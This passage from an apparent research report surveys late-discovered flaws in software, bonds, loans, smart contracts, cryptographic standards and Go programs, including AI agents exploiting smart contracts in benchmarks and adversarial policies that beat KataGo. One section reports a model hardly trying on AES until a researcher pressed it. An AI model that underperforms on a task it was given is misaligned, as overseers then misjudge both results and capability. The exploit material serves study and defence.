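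VulnCheck treats the low number of exploited CVEs, 2 of 442, as a sign that the danger was overstated. At the overall ratio of 1.4%, about six would have been exploited, though that ratio also counts attacks on CVEs from earlier years. Attackers may have found these flaws useless, or defenders may have fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the programme. Many attacks begin more than a year after publication, so it is too early to tell which explanation is right. The figure doesn't cover the 30,000 findings that Anthropic hasn't published.

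### From a written fix to an installed one

A maintainer's patch protects users only after they install it. Verizon's annual report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop, these organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists flaws attackers are already known to use, in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. That median presumably covers only completed repairs, since most of the flaws were not fully repaired.

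Part of the 2026 Verizon DBIR is based on more than a billion records from the security company Qualys (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Qualys analysts used survival analysis to track the share of vulnerable installations still unpatched each week after CISA listed the flaw. Even in well-run organisations, 60% to 70% of installations were still unpatched after seven days, according to CISO Platform. CISA now recommends patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

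Organisations often have good reasons to delay an update, since they have to find every machine that runs the software, check that the update won't break anything, and choose a time to restart the system. The median organisation had 16 of CISA's listed flaws to deal with, up from 11. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* says the data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery, so the surge can't explain the slowdown, though it may well make the next figures worse.

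The delay between writing a fix and installing it depends heavily on the kind of software. When the owner of an online service repairs it, every user gets the repair at once. Browsers such as Firefox update themselves within days on most machines. An office that installed WinRAR by hand may keep the vulnerable version for years, and the maker of a router may never send its customers an update. A count of written fixes doesn't reflect these differences.

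When an agent writes an importer for just one company, getting a fix and installing it are nearly the same step, because the company can install the fix as soon as it has it.

### When does a defender's find disarm an attacker?

Fixing a flaw hinders attackers only if they have already found it or would have found it later. Studies of rediscovery give an idea of how often different people find the same flaw. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study of about 200 secretly held zero-days, estimated that outsiders find 5.7% of such flaws within a year. In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws reported to the makers of browsers, Android and other software were found by someone else within a year.

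The gap probably exists because different kinds of people found the flaws in the two samples. RAND's came from professionals who sell or keep exploits and look for flaws that others will miss. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), a summary of the same research, notes that the price of an exploit depends mostly on its value and scarcity, not on the labour behind it, so its holder has a strong reason to avoid flaws that others will find. The flaws in the other study came from researchers who reported what they found, often with similar tools. A defender who wants to deprive spies of their exploits should expect a rate closer to the lower one.

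AI may have raised both rates, because many people now search the same programs with the same few models. In September Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November VulnCheck counted nearly 1,700 duplicates in the ledger, up from 2 in September. These duplicates made up about 23% of the public findings.

That share can't be read as a rediscovery rate, because such a sudden jump probably reflects a bulk update, and the duplicates may include flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice. Duplicates could also come from other defenders using Anthropic's models, which would be weak evidence of what attackers using different models would find. But if independent finders reported even half of the duplicates, someone else has a substantial chance of finding a flaw that waits in a queue for months, which makes it more important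 to fix flaws and to fix them quickly.

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers who hadn't found it. A simple model shows when this does more harm than good. Suppose that a flaw would otherwise stay in a program for four more years, and that attackers discover it at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year. If defenders do nothing, each installation is exposed for an average of

$$4-\frac{1-e^{-4\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

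years. With a 15% chance of discovery each year, $\lambda$ is 0.16 and the exposure is about 13 months. With RAND's 5.7% it is about five months.

Suppose a defender publishes a fix and attackers work out the flaw from it immediately. Users who install the fix after 43 days are exposed for those 43 days, which is shorter than either figure, but users who never install it are exposed for all four years. At the 15% rate, publishing the fix lowers average exposure only if fewer than 24% of users never install it. At RAND's rate, the limit is 8%.

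The model overstates the danger of publishing because it assumes that attackers exploit every flaw they learn of, when they exploit only a small percentage. Still, systems like the one Google described increase the risk to people who don't update. Keeping quiet about what a patch repairs no longer protects them much, since such a system reads the changed code rather than the announcement. The case for finding and fixing flaws is strong for software that updates itself, at any plausible rate of rediscovery, but much weaker for devices that most owners never update.

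Anthropic could directly measure how often fixing the flaws it finds would have deprived an attacker of an exploit. Whenever investigators discover attackers using a new zero-day, the company could check whether the flaw was already on its list of unpublished findings. A match would mean that defenders knew of the flaw before the attack was discovered but had not fixed it in time.

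## How do loopholes in contracts come to light?

Loopholes in contracts usually come to light when one side is short of money and somebody can profit from rereading the text. In early 2022 Russian government bonds were trading at or above face value, and few people had paid much attention to their terms. Then the invasion of Ukraine brought sanctions that made a default almost certain, and lawyers found more than half a dozen latent flaws in the contracts. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024), in *Contractual Landmines*, looked for 17 kinds of flaw in 100 government bonds sold between 2020 and 2022 and found at least one in every bond. They counted wording as a flaw only if somebody had already used it as leverage in a debt negotiation, so the bonds may contain other flaws.

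Contracts are harder to test than programs because a lawyer can't run a suspected attack and see what happens. The lawyer can argue that a contract has a loophole, but nobody knows whether it works until a court rules or the other side settles.

### Equal ranking in government bonds

Government bonds have long included a promise that they rank *pari passu* ("on equal footing") with the government's other debts. Lawyers copied the clause from one deal to the next for decades. They weren't sure what it was for, but they thought it was harmless and not worth deleting.

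Peru was the first country to suffer from it, after guaranteeing foreign loans to two Peruvian banks in 1983 and later defaulting. *Pari Passu and a Distressed Sovereign's Rational Choices* (Bratton, 2004) describes how most of the lenders agreed in 1996 to exchange the old debt for bonds with a lower face value or interest rate. Elliott Associates, a fund that specialised in distressed debt, refused and went to court. *Boilerplate and Contract Interpretation* (2017) traces the argument that made the clause dangerous to a declaration that the law professor Andreas Lowenfeld wrote for this case in 2000. On this reading, equal ranking requires equal payment, so a government that pays its other creditors in full must also pay the holdouts in full.

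Suppose a government owes $50 million in interest on its new bonds this year and $1 billion in overdue debt to holdouts. If it pays the whole $50 million, it must also pay the whole $1 billion. If it can't, the holdouts can ask a court to block the $50 million payment, which would put the government in default on the new bonds as well.

A Brussels appeal court sided with Elliott in September 2000. In 2011, creditors who had refused an earlier settlement with Argentina won in New York on the same argument, and they eventually forced the country to settle for billions of dollars. They had spent tens of millions on litigation, and some made an estimated return of more than 800%.

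Both sides of these bond deals had expensive lawyers, but nobody negotiating them had much reason to study the clause. The government's lawyers wrote most of the text. According to Scott and colleagues, the investment banks that nominally represented the future buyers were mainly interested in selling the bonds.

In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott (2012) drew on more than 200 interviews to find out why law firms kept the clause after the Brussels ruling. According to a review in Jotwell, most of the lawyers could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. One said that the firm's software let a junior lawyer produce a bond contract in three and a half minutes. Each firm also preferred to wait for others to change the clause first, because buyers might distrust a bond with unusual wording.

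Choi et al. (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, found that meaningful revisions began only in late 2014, three years after the New York rulings and 14 after the one in Brussels. In the meantime, governments issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the uncorrected clause. Around the time the revisions began, in October 2014, the International Monetary Fund's board endorsed wording that explicitly excludes proportional payment. It also endorsed stronger voting clauses that let a large majority of creditors bind the rest (IMF, *Third Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions*, 2017). By late 2018 the voting clauses were standard. The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the International Architecture for Resolving Private Sector Sovereign Debt* (2025) credits them with very high participation in bond restructurings and reports only one case of a holdout.

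Some repairs introduced new flaws. A newer kind of clause lets holders of more than half of a bond cancel a minority's demand for immediate repayment, so that a few holdouts can't wreck a settlement. Scott and colleagues point out that Uruguay's version applies only once the default is "cured, remedied or waived". A government that could cure its default wouldn't need a settlement, so holdouts can argue that the majority can't cancel their demand.

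### The J.Crew loan terms

In December 2016 the American clothing company J.Crew began to move its brand names out of its lenders' reach. The brands were *collateral*, property that the lenders could claim if the company failed to repay them. Buccola and Nini (2024), in *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, explain how this kind of transaction, called a *dropdown*, works:

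1. The loan contract lets the borrower create an *unrestricted subsidiary*, a company that it owns but that the loan's rules do not bind.
2. Other clauses let the borrower invest a limited amount in its subsidiaries, and it can invest property instead of cash.
3. When the property moves to the unrestricted subsidiary, the lenders' claim on it ends.
4. The subsidiary uses the property as collateral for new debt.

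J.Crew gave the new debt to holders of older, unsecured debt that was about to fall due. These holders had ranked behind the lenders but now had first claim on the brands.

The limit on investments offered weak protection because the borrower estimates the value of what it transfers. Buccola and Nini give the example of a company that moves intellectual property worth $500 million under a limit of $100 million. Each clause also had an ordinary use, such as letting a company finance a new line of business separately, so a reviewer who checked the clauses one at a time could have approved them all.

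Highly paid bankers and lawyers and experienced investors handled these contracts. But each investor typically bought only a small part of a loan, so they had little reason to pay for a close reading. A company running out of cash had far more reason to read closely, because without a loophole it often faced bankruptcy. Lenders sued over J.Crew's dropdown and several later ones, but every case settled, and by early 2024 no court had ruled on whether the basic manoeuvre was allowed.

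Buccola and Nini read 664 loan contracts from January 2016 to June 2022 to see how lenders responded. They also studied the *uptier*, which the mattress company Serta Simmons first completed in June 2020. In an uptier, a bare majority of lenders agrees to let the borrower create new debt that ranks above the existing loan, then swaps its own loans for some of that debt, leaving the remaining lenders behind them in line for repayment.

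| Share of new loans | Before the first case | By mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban unrestricted subsidiaries, which rules out dropdowns | about half | about half |
| Allow them but keep intellectual property out (share of loans that allow them) | none | more than half |
| Block uptiers by any means | about 40% | about 85% |
| Require every affected lender's consent to a lower ranking | about 10% | about 70% |

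Lenders took about a year to make protection against uptiers common, but protection for intellectual property hardly spread until 2020. Buccola and Nini conclude that lenders can change contracts quickly when they want to, and that they left most dropdowns possible because some borrowers value the flexibility. If so, some of these exploitable terms are risks that lenders accept for a price rather than flaws.

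The timing also suggests that lenders respond more to repeated attacks than to a single warning. Few companies copied J.Crew at first. Then five well-known companies carried out dropdowns in the second quarter of 2020, and clauses protecting intellectual property spread soon after.

A clause that addresses the last attack may be badly written or too narrow. Octus' *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers* reports that J.Crew protections reached a record high in 2025 but suggests that some investors treat them as a formality. CreditSights warns that exceptions can make these protections almost worthless. The law firm Cahill found that most new widely sold loans in the first half of 2025 had some version of the common protections but generally lacked protections against several newer tactics, such as moving assets to a different type of subsidiary.

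New wording also doesn't change existing loans. To close a loophole in one, lenders normally need the agreement of the borrower who may want to use it, whereas software users can install a patch without asking the attacker.

### Can AI find loopholes first?

Researchers have tested this most directly on tax law, where professionals are paid to search for loopholes. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) presents 36 known US tax-avoidance schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to write out and check. The researchers aim to build a system called Shelter Check that would find such schemes before tax advisers do, so that the government could close the loopholes.

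Researchers gave two models the relevant laws, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a complete scheme. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes would work, compared with 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new, as the researchers searched for an earlier record of it and found none. It gives the taxpayer most of an investment's loss, then gives other investors most of the matching gain later in the same tax year, which avoids a rule Congress had passed against this kind of trade.

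The models were less reliable at recognising schemes that fail. For each known scheme, the team changed one step so that the scheme could not work, then asked newer models whether it might still be legally viable. OpenAI's o3 answered yes for 12 of the 36, Gemini 2.5 for 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 for 20. When the models graded complete schemes, their grades correlated with the expert's at only 0.30 to 0.48 (1 would mean the same ranking).

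These models are all old, and current ones would probably do better. But a tax agency or lender that uses AI to look for loopholes will still need somebody to check the results, which takes expensive legal research. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) instead translate tax rules into a formal model and let simulated taxpayers explore it, treating unusually high profits as a sign of a possible scheme. This makes the law testable, but the translation is costly, and a mistake in it could hide a real loophole or create a false one.

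None of these studies of bonds, loans and taxes followed AI-drafted contracts into disputes, so they can't show whether such contracts hold up better or worse than human-drafted ones. Such a study could take a long time, since 17 years passed between Peru's guarantee and the Brussels ruling. Coding agents often copy flaws from the code around them, and a model that drafts bonds from existing examples would probably copy flaws from those examples too.

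### Contracts that are programs

A *smart contract* is a program that holds money on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays it out according to fixed rules. Anyone can inspect the program, and nobody can normally reverse a payment. Researchers can copy the ledger as it stood before a real attack, let an AI agent attack the copy, and count how much money the agent would have stolen.

In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. To rule out memorised answers, they looked separately at attacks that happened after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 such contracts, with up to eight attempts at each, and would have taken $3.7 million.

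They also ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulation on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. An attacker would therefore have made $109 per flaw on average:

$$\frac{3{,}694-3{,}476}{2}=109.$$

Defenders have a cost advantage. The attacker had to scan about 1,400 contracts, at a cost of $1,738, to find one worth robbing, while the owner of a single contract could have had it scanned for about $1.22. But many owners don't scan, and some can't be warned. Xiao and colleagues found a flaw in one contract but no way to contact its developer, and four days later a real attacker used the flaw to take about $1,000.

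Later benchmarks tested whether agents could find and repair flaws as well as exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) took its flaws mostly from public audit competitions. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 attacks that happened after every model tested had been released. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 past attacks.

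| | EVMbench | Peng, Wu and Zhou | CyberChainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the flaws | 40 audits | 22 attacks in 2026 | 541 attacks, 2020–2026 |
| Finding | 45.6% | 65% | 37.5% |
| Exploiting | 71.0% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Repairing | 41.5% | not tested | 23.4% |

The first two columns give the best result on each task, and the last gives GPT-5.5's scores. (The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* is the source for EVMbench's figures on finding and repairing.)

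Exploitation results differ so much mainly because the tests differ. CyberChainBench told agents which function was vulnerable and the type of flaw, and scored them by how much of the original attacker's profit they matched. Peng, Wu and Zhou gave no hints and required the agent to obtain whatever tokens the attack needed. None of the 110 attempts succeeded, although the best agent had identified 65% of the flaws. Their study dates from March, and newer models may do much better.

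The auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026) found that EVMbench also labels as high severity at least four flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

Published attacks can also inflate scores, because agents can find them online and copy them. In October, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Copying*, changed 203 real cases so that the flaw remained but the published attack no longer worked, for example by requiring the agent to register an account first. When the researchers gave agents the published attacks, this change lowered the agents' success rate by 10.9 percentage points on average. They tested six models, none of which were from Anthropic or OpenAI or among Google's strongest.

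### Why repair is difficult

Only 153 of CyberChainBench's 541 contracts had a mechanism that let the owner replace the code. The code in the other 388 could not be changed, so an owner who learned of a flaw would have had to get the money out before an attacker did.

Agents also struggled to write good patches for the contracts that could accept them. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the attack in 47.9% of cases, but in only 23.4% of cases did they also let every past legitimate transaction through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but met both conditions in just 1.1%, apparently because most of them blocked all transactions.

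When a contract's code can be replaced, attackers can also target the replacement process. In February 2025 thieves tricked the people who controlled a contract holding funds for the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit into approving a disguised upgrade, and stole more than $1.4 billion. Auditors had reviewed the contract but not the interface those people used to approve changes.

### Losses after an audit

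*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026. The largest loss was Bybit's. In 105 of the thefts, the victim had received at least one public audit. Those victims lost about $4.3 billion of the $7.76 billion total.

Projects that hold a lot of money are probably more likely both to pay for an audit and to attract thieves, so these figures don't show that audits fail to reduce theft. A fair comparison would look at audited and unaudited projects that hold similar sums, including those that nobody robbed.

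Beyer, who works for an auditing company, argues that most of the audited victims lost money for reasons outside the auditors' remit, such as stolen passwords and keys. Beyer puts nine of the 12 largest cases in this group, but the list of causes supports only eight, because it includes an $80 million theft from Fei and Rari through *reentrancy*, a well-known programming flaw in which an attacker calls a contract again before it has finished updating its records. The other four cases, which involved ordinary contract flaws, account for about $550 million of the $3.35 billion lost in all 12.

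Even the eight include some flaws that a broader review might have caught. One attacker used borrowed money to win a vote that controlled the Beanstalk project, then took $181 million. Beyer classes this as a governance attack outside the usual scope of an audit, but the voting rules were part of the design, and a reviewer who examined them could have found the flaw. An audit that excludes such rules can be accurate and still leave the owner open to this kind of attack.

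Confirmed losses from AI-written code are harder to find. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) discusses the lending service Moonwell as an example of the risks of AI-assisted programming. In February 2026, a configuration error caused Moonwell to value a token at $1.12 instead of about $2,200, and the resulting forced sales cost $1.78 million. But the paper does not establish that AI wrote the faulty configuration, so the case is weak evidence about AI-written code.

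### Rewards and the sums at risk

Attackers in CyberChainBench's cases made a median of $49,000 and an average of $2.1 million. Firefox's average bug bounty in the early 2010s was $3,000, about 6% of that median and 0.14% of that average. A conventional bounty would therefore be small compared with a typical theft, though a smart-contract owner can offer far more.

Many bounties pay according to a flaw's severity, as curl's did. In SCONE-bench, how much the attacker took depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and the complexity of the code made no clear difference. The reward for finding a smart-contract flaw should therefore grow with the balance at risk, so that finding a simple mistake in a contract holding $10 million pays more than finding an ingenious attack on one holding $10,000.

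Even a generous owner will struggle to pay as much for a report of a flaw as a thief could take by exploiting it. If an attacker has a 15% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise go unreported, and could then take $2.1 million, the owner's expected loss is $315,000. Paying more than that for a report would exceed the expected loss, yet a thief who already knows of the flaw can take almost seven times as much. The reward has to appeal to people who would rather be paid legally, and reach them before somebody else finds the flaw.

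## Do designs that survive expert review stay unbroken?

Designs that survive expert review are sometimes broken later. Experts had studied two cryptographic designs, SIKE and HAWK, for years before researchers found serious weaknesses in SIKE in 2022 and in HAWK in 2026. Two other designs from the same US programme, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, have survived so far and are now official standards. How much a design's survival tells us about its security depends on how capable its attackers have been, so that evidence can lose much of its value when a stronger attacker arrives.

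Cryptographers rely on such records because nobody can prove that today's main systems are secure without assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. The main evidence for that assumption is that many people have tried to solve the problem and failed.

### How an open competition works

In 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, began looking for cryptographic systems that would resist a future quantum computer, which could break much of the cryptography now in use. Teams submitted complete designs and estimated the computing resources needed for the best known attack on each. NIST published the designs, invited anyone to attack them, and narrowed the field over several rounds. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists public conferences from April 2018 to September 2025. The first three standards appeared in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*,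 a NIST project page.

Researchers can build a reputation by publishing an attack that breaks a candidate, so they have a reason to look for one even without a bounty. The design they study is also small and fixed, unlike software that changes every week. But the process takes years and depends on a limited number of specialists, so few designs receive this much attention.

Partial progress in attacking cryptography is also visible, because cryptographers measure an attack by the number of steps it needs, written as a power of two. If a new attack lowers that number from $2^{128}$ to $2^{120}$, it is 256 times faster but still impossible to run. Designers who see the estimates falling can choose larger keys before anyone is in danger.

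### SIKE and HAWK

SIKE was broken without any such warning. It was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, and its central idea dated from 2011. In July 2022, a few weeks after NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round of evaluation, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes SIKE as completely broken in an hour on a laptop. The attack used a theorem from 1997, so the necessary mathematics predated SIKE, but nobody had published the connection.

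HAWK is a *digital signature* scheme, a way to verify who produced a message or a piece of software. Its international team included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a much faster attack. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The Hacker News (2026) gives the revised estimates:

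| Version | Estimated attack cost before | Estimated attack cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ |

(The last two rows count basic logic operations, so they aren't directly comparable with the first.)

At a billion steps a second, the attack on HAWK-256 would now take about five minutes instead of 585 years. Anthropic describes the result as halving HAWK's key strength, because the designers would need keys twice as large to restore the original security, although the exponents in the table fall by less than half, between 28% and 41%. Doubling the keys would remove many of HAWK's advantages over its rivals, so the attack was serious even though it remains far from practical against the larger versions.

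The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped the model organise its work. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of symmetry would allow a faster attack, but had left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK. One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second copy pursued it and eventually convinced the first.

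Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours later, having already had weeks to check the mathematics.

### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme, did better in a similar test. Both use *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their designers gave the lattices extra algebraic structure to make the systems faster, and cryptographers had long wondered whether an attacker could exploit that structure.

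On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does exploit it. The cost of earlier attacks grows exponentially with the size $n$ of each structured component. The cost of the new one grows *quasi-polynomially*, roughly as

$$n^{c\log_2 n}=2^{c(\log_2 n)^2},$$

where $c$ depends on the number of components. To see the difference, take $c=1$. Doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 then raises the cost from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$, whereas the cost of an attack that takes $2^n$ steps would rise from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$.

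The real attack needs far more computation than this example suggests. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks on them need far fewer operations and are still impractical. The standards also keep $n$ at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so the result doesn't directly describe how their security grows.

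NIST (2026) assessed the work and said it remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change could be a larger risk than the attack. But Ryan wants cryptographers to reassess the strength of the standards' keys, and CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. It isn't yet clear whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

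The same work also provided some evidence that lattice systems are secure. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems without the extra structure. CIRG counts this as meaningful support for the unstructured systems, which are slower but have less structure for attackers to exploit.

### How much is a record of survival worth?

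Suppose a design has survived $E$ expert-years of attack and faces another $e$ expert-years next year. For somebody who starts with no idea how much effort a break would take, a version of Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a break next year at

$$\frac{e}{E+e}.$$

If ten experts have worked on the design for ten years and continue for another, the chance that they break it in that year is 10/110, or about 9%. If AI makes next year's work equivalent to 100 expert-years, the chance rises to 50%, although the design hasn't changed. If the design survives that year and faces the same effort the year after, the chance falls to 33%. A stronger attacker therefore makes past survival weaker evidence, but surviving that attacker quickly restores confidence in the design. The formula depends on effort rather than calendar years, so a cipher that nobody examined for 20 years is no less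 likely to be broken because of its age.

The formula counts all expert-years equally, so it overestimates how likely old designs are to stay unbroken. Ten more years of work on SIKE by people who had never considered the 1997 theorem might have found nothing. If a new attacker brings ideas that earlier ones never tried, most of the earlier effort is irrelevant, and the design should be judged almost as if it were new.

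A design's reputation can also discourage attacks on it. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data since 2001. At first the model made no serious attempt, writing that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. After the researcher pressed it several times, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The full cipher remains unbroken. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, the runs would have looked like another failed attack on AES, even though the model had hardly tried.

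Attacks on versions of a cipher with fewer rounds show how much safety margin is left. For LEA, a cipher for small devices, the best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed about $2^{86}$ steps. Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has 11 more rounds, but an overseer who knew only that LEA was unbroken would have missed this loss of safety margin.

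Some attempts to break ciphers never become public, because an intelligence agency that succeeds has good reason to keep quiet. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the US National Security Agency already knew of weaknesses that AI companies recently reported to the government. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies describe the weaknesses as mathematical and say they "have always existed". They also say that NIST's new standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

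Neither company has named the systems or published its methods, so outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. Several of the informed guesses Soghoian collects point to elliptic curves, which cryptographers first proposed using in 1985. If those guesses are right, the weaknesses went unreported through four decades of public study.

CIRG recommends that AI companies report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. With those figures, a failed attack would add a known amount to $E$.

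### Was HAWK caught in time?

Anthropic argues that the HAWK result is cryptography research working as intended, because NIST's process exists to find weaknesses before anyone deploys a design. The argument is strong because HAWK was still a candidate, so no user had to install a fix, and its designers had a working demonstration to check. Several candidates in the earlier contest also turned out to be insecure before they could become standards.

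But the timing was partly luck. Two rounds of expert review had missed the weakness, and the model that found it became available while NIST was still considering HAWK. If NIST had finished its review a few years earlier, HAWK might have been in use by the time of the attack. ML-KEM was already in use in November. According to Ryan, most web browsers support it, and so do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. A practical attack would have affected all of them.

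Organisations that run such reviews could therefore repeat them whenever a much stronger attacker becomes available, even for designs they have already approved. Each search costs about $100,000, which is cheap for a standard that billions of people use. Checking the results may take longer than the search. Anthropic's researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it, but two of them needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES attack, which the model had found in a week.

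### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, learned its strategy mostly through *self-play*, playing huge numbers of games against itself. It also searches through possible continuations before each move. It became much stronger than any human, and many players, including professionals, have used it for practice and analysis since 2019. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found serious weaknesses in KataGo that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited before.

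The team trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker couldn't see KataGo's internal settings, but it could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

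A new attacker, trained against the repaired version, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It also beat the original version, winning 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough to outplay the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

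Yet this attacker loses to human amateurs. A single scale such as Elo can't represent these results, because amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

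KataGo's strong ordinary play did not reveal the weakness because such rings are rare in ordinary games. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that self-play produces too few of them for the program to learn to evaluate them well. When one did appear, KataGo was playing both sides, so both were likely to misjudge it in the same way. Even in games it was losing, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

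### Why the repairs did not hold

After Wang and colleagues reported the weakness, KataGo's developer added examples of such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original kind was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program:

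| Program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row is a different attacker. All but the first used some version of the ring.

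After nine rounds, the repaired KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had already met. The repairs also made new attacks harder. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions, the attacker that won 81% of games in the fourth row won only 4%, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the unrepaired program. But the attacker that won 81% needed less than 5% as much computing power to train as the program it beat, and the one that won 42% needed 26%.

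KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. To a human, a larger ring or a different group of stones inside it makes little difference. KataGo's developer points out that the number of variations is enormous, and that once an attacker finds a flaw it can exploit, it has little reason to look for another. Each attack therefore reveals one or two flaws and leaves many others undiscovered. Training the attackers also took 18 times as much computing power as the retraining, which limited how many examples the team could collect.

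The attack in the first row exploited a rule against repeating earlier positions and did not use a ring. KataGo's developer found that the network ignored the exact version of the rule in the positions where it mattered. According to the developer, the exact version changes the best move in fewer than one position in a thousand, so an ordinary match would almost never expose this mistake.

The rule against early passing worked completely because the team could state exactly what KataGo must not do. Nobody has found an equally simple rule for rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, or training a program against many different opponents, might eventually work.

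The gap between ordinary strength and resistance to attack also appears in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studied programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Some programs were closely matched when they played each other, but their results differed by 28 percentage points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The researchers trained only one such opponent per program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

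The trick may still work in Go. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the champion Ke Jie said in an August livestream that people can beat top programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving them nine stones. His remark was not a test of current versions. A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo two games to one, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin apparently used no such trick and had a two-stone head start, whereas the Go expert who had learned the ring attack could beat an older version while giving it nine stones.

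## Can a model be trained on flaws that are discovered late?

Developers can train a model on flaws discovered late, but by then it may have written the same flaw thousands of times. They can find flaws sooner by attacking the model's code during training. In one comparison, a reward based on running attacks produced more secure code than rewards from checkers that only read the code. There is still little evidence that such training protects against new kinds of attack.

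### Christiano's low-stakes argument

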